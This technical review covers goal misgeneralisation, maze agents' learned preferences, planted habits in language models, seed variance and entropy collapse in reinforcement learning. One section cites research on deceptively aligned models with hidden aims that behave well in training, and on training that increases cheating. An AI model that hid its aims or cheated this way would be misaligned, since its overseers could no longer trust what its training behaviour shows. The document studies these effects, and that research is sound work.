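In the solvable models, two policies can earn the same reward in training but act differently in unseen states because they started from different parameters. To test this in a real network, researchers have to run the same training from different starting points and compare how the resulting policies act in unseen states. The clearest such experiments use maze agents that had already learned another goal, or language models that researchers had deliberately taught a habit. The evidence about the effect of random starting weights is much weaker.

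### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still get past obstacles, but they were not heading for the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

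In training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so the objective was underdetermined. The experiment changed the levels but not the networks' starting weights, so it does not show why the agents learned one goal rather than the other. The cause could be the architecture, how easy each goal is to recognise, the starting weights, or some combination of these.

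### Maze agents that learn one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the training history. Each episode took place in a new 8 × 8 maze containing an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

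They first used PPO to train 12 agents from random weights, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, which was a red or black object. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 with the originals. The 12 agents that shared a second goal had the same second stage of training but different starting networks.

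The tests put two objects in each maze, an arrangement these agents had never seen in training. The 24 test objects, which included some colours and shapes that had never served as goals, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any. Unless one of the two was its training goal, the reward had given the agent no reason to prefer either. For a later analysis, they trained another 190 agents, for a total of 298. Some of the new agents trained with a *distractor*, a second object that gave no reward.

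*Elo scores*, which were designed to rank chess players, summarise each agent's preferences. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. The agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 64 per cent of the time if the difference is 100 points, and about 91 per cent of the time if it is 400. The scores fit only if the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, no set of scores can describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

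Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7 per cent of these predictions were correct. The agents therefore had largely coherent preferences in unseen mazes, although the training objective did not require this.

### How earlier goals affect later ones

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

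Preferences from earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across agents trained on two goals in sequence, features found only in the first goal scored much higher than in similar agents never trained on those features.

When the first and second goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and blocked much of the learning about the new feature. Agents trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but they learned much less about crosses than agents trained only on a red cross.

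A possible reason is that an agent has little left to learn from the reward if it already reaches the new goal reliably. In the training curves, performance often dropped and then recovered when the goal changed, but some agents had no drop because the new goal shared a feature they already pursued.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. Each object has a value

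$$v=\varphi\cdot S w,$$

where φ marks which of ten colours and shapes the object has. The matrix S describes how learning about one feature affects the others, and it is the same for every agent. If the maze contains only that object, the model assumes that the agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

The method simulates each training stage by gradient ascent on this probability plus an entropy bonus of weight τ. Without a distractor, the gradient is

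$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^{\top}\varphi .$$

The middle factors are the p(1 − p) of the two-action softmax. Learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If a stage runs until then, the value of any other object, with features φ′, changes from v′₀ to

$$v'=v'_0+k\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_0\right),\qquad k=\frac{\varphi'\cdot SS^{\top}\varphi}{\varphi\cdot SS^{\top}\varphi},$$

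where v₀ is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The ratio k has the same role as the kernel ratio in a neural network, which determines how far an update in one state carries over to another.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value to the preferences of all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value stops rising at about 1.43. The table uses their fitted S and τ for a red cross and a red diamond, but sets the starting values to zero for simplicity.

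| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After the agent trains on the red diamond, it already assigns the red cross a value of 0.60, because the cross is also red. The second stage has to add only 0.83, so the agent learns less about crosses. The value of a cross also depends on whether it appears in the first goal or the second. Brown and Young observed this order effect when the goals shared a feature, but found no strong effect when the goals had no feature in common.

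The predictions were tested by measuring the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes. The method was also fitted to agents with one training stage and used to predict the preferences of agents with two.

| Prediction based on | Error, all agents | Error when fitted on one stage and tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All the goals, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
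| The last goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting separate feature values to each agent's own test results still left an error of 0.125. Latent policy gradients removed about 89 per cent of the error above 0.125 that came from guessing equal probabilities, and knowing only the last goal removed about 67 per cent. Earlier goals therefore mattered, but their order added little on average.

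This is good evidence that training history affects behaviour in unseen states, but each agent had only one random seed, so the difference between any two agents could be partly due to chance. Averaging over many combinations of goals reduces this problem. Another limitation is that all the agents used PPO and the same kind of image-processing network, which other researchers have found to favour shape over colour.

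The Elo scores show that an agent's preferences are consistent, but not that they match what its designers wanted. The agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept looking for blue objects. Its training history makes this preference predictable, but the reward in its second stage did not require it.

### Language models with a planted habit

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas and colleagues chose, before reinforcement learning, how the starting model would behave on questions outside the training set. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and 375 multiple-choice questions. They made two copies of each question, labelled "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", and wrote answers to both as two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse.

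After supervised training on the resulting 1,500 transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning then used only A questions and rewarded correct answers, regardless of which name the model used. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the two sets of questions differed only in their labels.

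Training on B questions produced the opposite result. Barzdukas and colleagues also tried larger models and other ways of distinguishing the two policies:

| Model and planted habit | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, refuses | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refuses | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, gives the next letter after the correct one | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
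| Gemma 3 4B, refuses one of two kinds of question, with no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasons in English or Chinese instead of using names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

The first and third rows compare starting points most directly. In both cases, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to A questions, and the models reached similar final accuracy on them. But on B questions, one model refused and the other mostly tried to give a wrong letter, as each had learned to do from the supervised transcripts.

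In this experiment, the reward selected Alice because she scored higher than Bob on A questions. The effect of this on B questions depended on the starting model. A larger version had 20 policies, each answering questions with three of six labels. Training on questions with three of the labels raised accuracy on those questions to about 60 per cent and reduced it to zero on the rest.

In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three policies, each of which refused questions labelled with a year after its cut-off. The cut-off was 2024 in 80 per cent of the training transcripts, 2025 in 15 per cent and 2026 in 5 per cent. The researchers then used only questions labelled 2025 for reinforcement learning. The policies with 2025 and 2026 cut-offs answer these questions equally well, so they earned equal rewards.

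The policy with the 2025 cut-off ended with a share of 81 per cent, which left at most 19 per cent for the 2026 policy. The ratio between them therefore rose from 3 to 1 in the transcripts to at least 4 to 1. This fits the proof that softmax training amplifies an initial preference between equally rewarded options. However, the experiment used only one set of starting shares. Swapping the two policies' starting shares would be a better test, because the same training on 2025 questions should then produce a model that usually answers 2026 questions too.

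A second round of training, on 2026 questions, raised the 2026 policy's share to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, because every policy in the starting mixture refused to answer them.

These models are deliberately artificial. The supervised transcripts included the kinds of question that reinforcement learning later left out, so the experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a habit a model already has, but not what a model does with prompts unlike any in its earlier training. Barzdukas and colleagues call their results an existence proof, and found it hard to remove the labels, names and other simplifications all at once.

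### Equally rewarded motivations

Reward usually depends on what a model does, not on the internal process behind it. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward therefore constrains a model's motivations even less than its actions. The essay uses "motivations" to mean high-level features that influence behaviour across many environments, not felt desires. A nice model and a deceptively nice one can do the same things in training, earn the same rewards, and act differently only in new situations.

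If so, the motivations a model starts with, or happens to try early in training, could determine how it generalises. The essay cites several findings that fit this view. For example, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, but the effect largely disappears when the training presents the behaviour as educational. Training on correct outcomes can also increase cheating if the accompanying reasoning is about finding exploits.

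The essay calls this evidence "suggestive rather than decisive", because none of the findings separates the effect of motivations from the effect of actions. It also considers the objection that motivations are only people's interpretation of patterns of behaviour. The maze experiments do not settle this objection, because Elo scores describe an agent's choices without showing what inside the network produces them.

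Two motivations may also earn unequal rewards. Geodesic points out that a model with a hidden aim might sometimes act on it during training, so that motivation would produce the rewarded behaviour less reliably. Training could then strengthen a sincere motivation even if it started out much weaker.

One of Geodesic's proposed experiments would test a simpler case by teaching a model a harmless habit, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and varying how often the habit appeared in the training examples. Researchers would then train the model on a task where the habit did not affect the reward, and measure how much of the habit remained.

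### Changing only the random seed

Two training runs with different random seeds usually start from different weights. But the seed can also affect which actions the agent samples and which environments it trains in, so a difference between seeds does not show that the starting weights caused it. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning results can change with the seed and with details of the code. *Memory or a Clock* (2026) adds that when maps are generated automatically, a score also depends on which maps are in the test and on chance during the test episodes.

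*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports test success rates from about 26 to 67 per cent across runs of an 8 × 8 task that differed only in their seed. Two runs had similar success rates in training, 39 and 40 per cent, but reached 67 and 43 per cent in the test, so the training results did not predict which agent would do better. The test rates are averages over all episodes, so they do not show how much of the difference arose in unseen states.

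Seeds mattered less in *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studied offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The average variances correspond to a typical spread of about 3 to 8 percentage points. This may be because an offline agent's early choices cannot change which states it learns from. But the tasks and algorithms also differed from those in the 8 × 8 experiment, so the comparison is not enough to confirm this.

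With few seeds, it can be hard to tell the effect of a reward from chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The three runs with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards.

Chance during testing can also look like an effect of the starting weights. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot policies trained by imitation. When it tested the same trained policy twice, the two results differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. For one type of policy, the seed fixed the initial weights, and one seed seemed to have a lasting effect. But the researchers singled out that seed after seeing the results and call the evidence weak.

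A cleaner experiment would start several runs from each of several sets of weights, with a different sampling seed for each run. If starting weights matter, runs with the same starting weights should act more alike in unseen states than runs with different ones.

### Does low action entropy make the starting point matter more?

The maze and language-model experiments do not answer this question. Brown and Young gave every agent the same entropy bonus (coefficient 0.01) and did not compare agents with different action entropies. Barzdukas and colleagues changed the planted habits and the training questions but did not vary entropy separately.

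Low entropy can make a starting preference more visible without any further learning. In the language-model tests, Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy at a *temperature* of zero, which means that the model always produces its most likely next token. They suspect that this magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture. A model that chooses Alice 52 per cent of the time when it samples normally will choose her every time at temperature zero.

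Low entropy during training could have a different effect. In Brown and Young's formula, the part of an unseen object's value that depends on the starting values is v′₀ − kv₀, which does not contain τ. If two agents start with different values and then train with a smaller entropy bonus, the gap between their values for that object stays the same, while the part that training adds, k/τ, grows. The starting point then matters less in relative terms for objects similar to the goal. (This is an inference from the formula, which Brown and Young did not test.)

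The result changes if the earlier stages also used the smaller bonus. If all values start at zero, each is then proportional to 1/τ, so halving τ doubles both the old preferences and the new ones. Their relative strength stays the same, but the agent's choices become more extreme.

The formula also leaves out the effect of entropy on which states an agent visits. A less random agent may visit fewer states, which would leave more of its starting behaviour unchanged. An experiment could separate these effects by training agents from several starting networks at several levels of entropy bonus. Each combination would be trained twice, once on the agent's own experience and once on recorded experience shared by all the agents. If low entropy increased the differences between agents from different starting networks only when they collected their own data, narrower experience would be the likely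 cause.

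## Experiments on language models: entropy collapse and new tasks

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is to add the next token. If the model can use tools, the environment also adds text, such as the output of a program. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, sometimes after supervised training on example answers, so the initial policy already has much useful behaviour.

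A language model's state is the text so far, and almost every state is literally unseen. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token continuations, so a new answer soon becomes a text that training never included. It is more useful to ask how closely a text resembles the training texts, for example when a model trained on mathematics receives a coding task.

Action entropy is also easy to misread because researchers usually report its average per token. One of the trained models below reached an average of 0.018 nats, which looks almost deterministic. Over a 1,000-token answer, that adds up to 18 nats, the same entropy as a uniform choice among about 66 million answers. Many of those answers would differ only in wording, so the average does not show how many different approaches the model would try.

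### Comparing answers to the same question

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known solutions or code with tests. A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

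$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)},$$

and every token in the answer receives this advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so the group produces no update. This always happens when the answers are identical, but it also happens when the model gives eight different wrong answers.

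Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected gradient on a prompt vanishes when the reward's standard deviation under the model is small, even if the average reward is far from the maximum. The main idea fits in one line. The gradient is the average of the score (the derivative of the answer's log-probability) multiplied by the reward minus its mean, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

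$$\|\nabla J(x)\|\;\le\;\mathrm{std}(r)\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\|^2}.$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. If the reward is pass-or-fail, its standard deviation is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.1 at 1 per cent and 0.03 at 0.1 per cent. The standard deviation is usually small for a near-deterministic model, but it is also small for a model that gives varied answers that are all wrong.

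GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the updates from groups with only one or two successes, but a group with none still provides no learning signal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a short phase of supervised training beforehand helped, and that labelled answers for as few as 1 per cent of the inputs could be enough.

### How reward rises as entropy falls

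Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly entropy falls during training. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. In their standard runs, they used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they discarded prompts on which every answer earned the same reward.

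Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then approached zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93 per cent.

Within each run, a simple curve described the relation between accuracy on held-out problems, R, and entropy, H:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 16 per cent at an entropy of 1 nat, 37 per cent at 0.5 nats and 50 per cent at zero. The last figure, b − a, is the highest accuracy the model could reach by lowering its entropy.

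Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three algorithms followed the same curve on one of the models, and a and b changed smoothly with model size.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) later derives the curve as an approximation, assuming that the fully trained model always succeeds and that the learning rate shrinks exponentially.

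However, a good fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the gains. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Researchers can test this by changing entropy directly, and the results do not support a fixed trade-off between entropy and gains.

In one such test, Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. One version kept entropy more than ten times higher than standard GRPO. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for one with 32 billion. An ordinary entropy bonus was less useful. Coefficients of 0.001 or below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 stabilised entropy but did not beat the other methods.

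Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept entropy near its starting level by adjusting the entropy bonus during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.4 per cent on mathematical benchmarks before training. It reached 45.4 per cent when entropy was maintained and 45.0 per cent in a GRPO run where entropy fell to 0.018 nats. A model can therefore improve a great deal without losing entropy, although maintaining it added little here.

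However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which minimising entropy improved performance, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance at all. Cui and colleagues also say their relation may not be universal, because researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns.

### Which updates lower entropy

Entropy falls when training makes likely tokens more likely. For a tabular softmax policy, Cui and colleagues show that a small policy-gradient step of size η changes the entropy in a state by approximately

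$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a|s),\;\pi(a|s)A(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and one token's value is 1 higher than the other's. If the likely token is better, the covariance is about 0.036 and entropy falls. If the rare token is better, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises by the same amount.

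A pretrained model usually already gives its best answers a fairly high probability, so the covariance tends to be positive. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted the right answer.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the approximation on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. The approximation correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change.

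Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Training makes such a token more likely and all the others less likely. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, this narrows its distribution. A negative advantage makes the sampled token less likely, which usually widens the distribution.

They tested this by leaving some tokens out of training. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats without the negative-advantage tokens and at 0.88 nats without the positive-advantage ones. The results refine the covariance account more than they contradict it. Raising a rare token's probability still increases entropy, but rare tokens make up only a small part of the sample.

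The algorithm's limits on each update also matter. GRPO uses *clipping*, a method from PPO that stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, usually 20 per cent, since the model generated the data. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at about 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08.

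A variant called DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more in each update. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising this limit prevented entropy collapse.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general formula that does not assume a lookup table:

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\,L(s,a')\,u(s,a)^{\top}u(s,a')\big].$$

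Here α is the step size, L is how far a token's log-probability is above the average, and u is the score. The product of the two scores measures how much an update to one token changes another, much as the neural tangent kernel does for states. The formula holds only for small steps and describes the effect of updates in a single state.

Petrenko and colleagues also traced part of the collapse to rounding in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format in which many training programs store log-probabilities. They proved that this rounding biases the measured change in a token's probability upwards. The bias reduces entropy both by making a rising probability seem to reach the upper limit too early and by making a falling one seem not to have reached the lower limit when it has.

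When they removed this rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in one DAPO run rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They conclude that numerical precision, rather than the algorithms themselves, may have caused some of the collapses other researchers have reported.

### Entropy and accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then compared its entropy on prompts from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Entropy fell on both, but more on the mathematical prompts.

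This supports the idea of Sedlmeier and colleagues that training lowers entropy most in familiar states. It also shows that updates from mathematical answers affect the model's predictions on unrelated text. But the comparison covers only one model and two benchmarks, and it measures how well the model predicts the words of the prompt, not how varied its answers are. Prompt entropy also predicted accuracy poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 across three mathematical benchmarks.

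The same experiments link low entropy to *miscalibration*, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the model generally gave correct answers a higher probability per token than incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of both but narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a weaker indicator of whether an answer was correct.

Jin and colleagues then changed the entropy bonus and kept the rest of the training the same. A negative bonus, which rewards low entropy, made the miscalibration worse. Positive bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it, and the larger bonus reduced it more. Four settings on one model are limited evidence, but deliberately changing the objective is a better test of cause than observing a correlation within a single run.

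Miscalibration need not mean lower accuracy on new tasks. Jin and colleagues published scores for 19 ways of training the same model on mathematics, with final entropies from 0.015 to 0.88 nats. The table averages the five runs with the lowest final entropy and the five with the highest. "Other tasks" are coding and instruction following, and the model had 64 attempts at each problem. (The grouping is a calculation from their scores, not one of their own analyses.)

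| Score | Before training | Five lowest-entropy runs | Five highest-entropy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 20.4% | 44.3% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics, at least one success in 64 | 68.4% | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Other tasks, average accuracy | 13.2% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Other tasks, at least one success in 64 | 55.3% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

Runs with higher entropy solved a wider range of problems in mathematics, where the model had trained, but did slightly worse on the other tasks. If low entropy made models brittle in general, the higher-entropy runs should have done better in the last two rows of the table. The runs also differed in other ways, so the table can't show that low entropy helped.

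The relation also differed between the two other tasks. During training, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with average coding accuracy and +0.63 with average accuracy in following instructions. Entropy falls as training goes on, so these figures may partly reflect how long the model had trained.

Narrower training data had a similarly mixed effect. Jin and colleagues compared the model trained on about 600 similar problems with the same model trained on all 17,000. The narrower data lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.024 nats, and average accuracy rose slightly in mathematics and on the other tasks. But the share of mathematical problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4 to 69.6 per cent.

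### Learning a second task

All these tests measure how a model performs on new tasks without further training. Petrenko and colleagues tested whether preserving entropy makes a model better at learning a new kind of task. They trained Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first on one kind of task and then on another.

One task was competition mathematics, with 563 training problems and 60 test problems. The other was AppWorld, in which an agent completes tasks using simulated apps. AppWorld has 90 training tasks and two test sets, one with 168 ordinary tasks and one with 417 harder tasks. Some models learned mathematics first and others AppWorld, and each started its second task from its best checkpoint on the first.

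The comparison included GRPO, DAPO and a new method called REPO. REPO changes the advantage of each token to

$$A'(s,a)=A(s,a)-\beta\,L(s,a),$$

which reduces the reward for tokens that are already likely and increases it for rare ones. In its basic form it is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The experiments used an approximate version that rescales the advantages. A controller strengthens the correction when entropy falls below its starting level and weakens or reverses it when entropy rises above that level.

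Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy during ordinary training on a single task. In the two-stage experiment, models that had trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than those that had trained with DAPO or REPO, whichever task came first. Each learning curve was an average over three random seeds.

The result fits the calculations for small policies. A low-entropy model rarely tries alternatives, and more groups of its answers earn identical rewards. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly argues that low entropy limits the size of the gradient when training continues.

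Entropy may not be the only cause, because the algorithms also changed the models in other ways during the first task. If each model kept the same algorithm for the second task, part of the difference could also come from how each algorithm learns AppWorld or mathematics. A stronger test would train every model on the second task with one algorithm, and raise the GRPO model's entropy before that training. If that model then learned as fast as the others, low entropy would be the likely cause.

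Petrenko and colleagues also report that a checkpoint's accuracy correlates with the policy's total entropy over all earlier training steps. That total can only increase during training, and accuracy usually increases too, so the two would correlate to some extent even if entropy had no effect on accuracy. The comparison between algorithms is better evidence. Methods that kept entropy high usually reached higher final accuracy, especially on AppWorld.

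The paper's best AppWorld results came from a simpler algorithm, with no special correction, that used each batch of data only once and ran with more precise arithmetic. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 79 per cent on the ordinary test set and 71 per cent on the harder one. The algorithm loses less entropy than GRPO because it does not train repeatedly on old data.

### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

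If training only makes answers that a pretrained model can already produce more likely, it could raise accuracy while reducing the number of problems the model can ever solve. Researchers measure this effect with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 99 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 increases from 26 to 49.5 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

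Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used.

Cui and colleagues partly agree. They argue that there is a ceiling if training exhausts a model's entropy, and that their curve can predict it, but they attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) takes the stronger position, stated in its subtitle, that every gain in pass@1 "has a pass@k price". It derives both the loss in pass@k and the entropy curve from one mechanism, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor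 that grows exponentially with its reward.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied to the first claim in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, limiting how far it moved from a reference model that they periodically replaced with a newer version. The trained model beat its base model at pass@k on many tasks, including some where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This suggests that the usual result depends partly on short training and narrow data.

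Another reply is that the measure gives credit for correct final answers even when the reasoning is bad, which can sometimes happen when a model has hundreds of attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer as correct only if a second language model also judged its reasoning to be sound. By that measure, the trained model kept its advantage on competition problems even with many attempts. The result depends on how reliably the second model judges reasoning.

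In Jin and colleagues' results, the effect of training depended heavily on the task. After training on mathematics, 17 of the 19 models solved more mathematical problems within 64 attempts than the base model, and 18 solved more coding problems. All 19 did worse on instruction following. The base model succeeded at least once on 80.5 per cent of those prompts, compared with 61 to 73 per cent for the trained models. Sixty-four attempts may be too few to show whether the models became less able to find the rarest solutions in mathematics.

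### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers, but supervised fine-tuning can narrow them more harmfully. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, a model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

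| Task with changed rules | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success rate | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

These results are for the text versions of the tasks, and the versions with images showed the same pattern. Supervised training rewarded the model for copying answers that always used the old rules, so the model learned those rules along with the skill. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success and improved performance under the new rules too.

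The experiment shows that a reinforcement-learning policy can improve at both its training task and a changed version of that task. It can't show whether entropy affects generalisation, because it does not compare two models with equal entropy. Both methods began from a model that had already had some supervised training. Without that training, the model did not follow the instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

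In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models to the same accuracy on a new task and found that reinforcement learning damaged earlier abilities less than supervised training did. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of answers the model already gives. Suppose a starting model solves a task by method A 10 per cent of the time, by method B 1 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Of all models that always succeed, the closest to the starting model keeps the original ratio between the methods, with a KL divergence of 2.2 nats. A model that always uses A is 2.3 nats away. If human demonstrations always use B, a model that copies them is 4.6 nats away.

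Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by constructing supervised examples that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence from the starting model. Training on these examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which reinforcement learning tends to do, as can supervised training with the right data.

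The example also shows that a model can have low entropy without having changed much from the starting model. A model that always uses method A has zero entropy over methods, yet it is closer to the starting model than one that splits its answers equally between B and a new method that the starting model almost never used.

### What a pretrained start changes

A maze agent that starts from random weights behaves mostly arbitrarily in states that training does not affect, but a pretrained language model already behaves sensibly on most prompts that reinforcement learning leaves out. It can still answer a history question after training on algebra because the updates have not erased that ability. The language model therefore benefits from keeping its initial behaviour on untrained prompts, and the risk is that the updates change that behaviour too much.

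Those updates can also help on tasks outside the training data. Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, and in one GRPO run its average accuracy rose from 3.6 to 12.4 per cent on coding and from 22.7 to 29.8 per cent on instruction following. Training had therefore changed the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. But in the same run, the share of instruction prompts on which the model succeeded at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5 to 70.4 per cent.

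Pretraining also changes how soon low entropy becomes a problem. If the starting model solves a task in one attempt out of four, about 90 per cent of groups of eight answers contain at least one success, so training can begin at once. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 1,000 contains a success. A few supervised examples can then help more than a higher sampling temperature, because they show the model an answer it would almost never produce by itself.

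A pretrained model can bring bad habits as well as useful skills into reinforcement learning, and training does not directly correct a habit that never affects the reward. Barzdukas and colleagues' models, for example, refused questions outside the reinforcement-learning set because earlier supervised training had taught them to.
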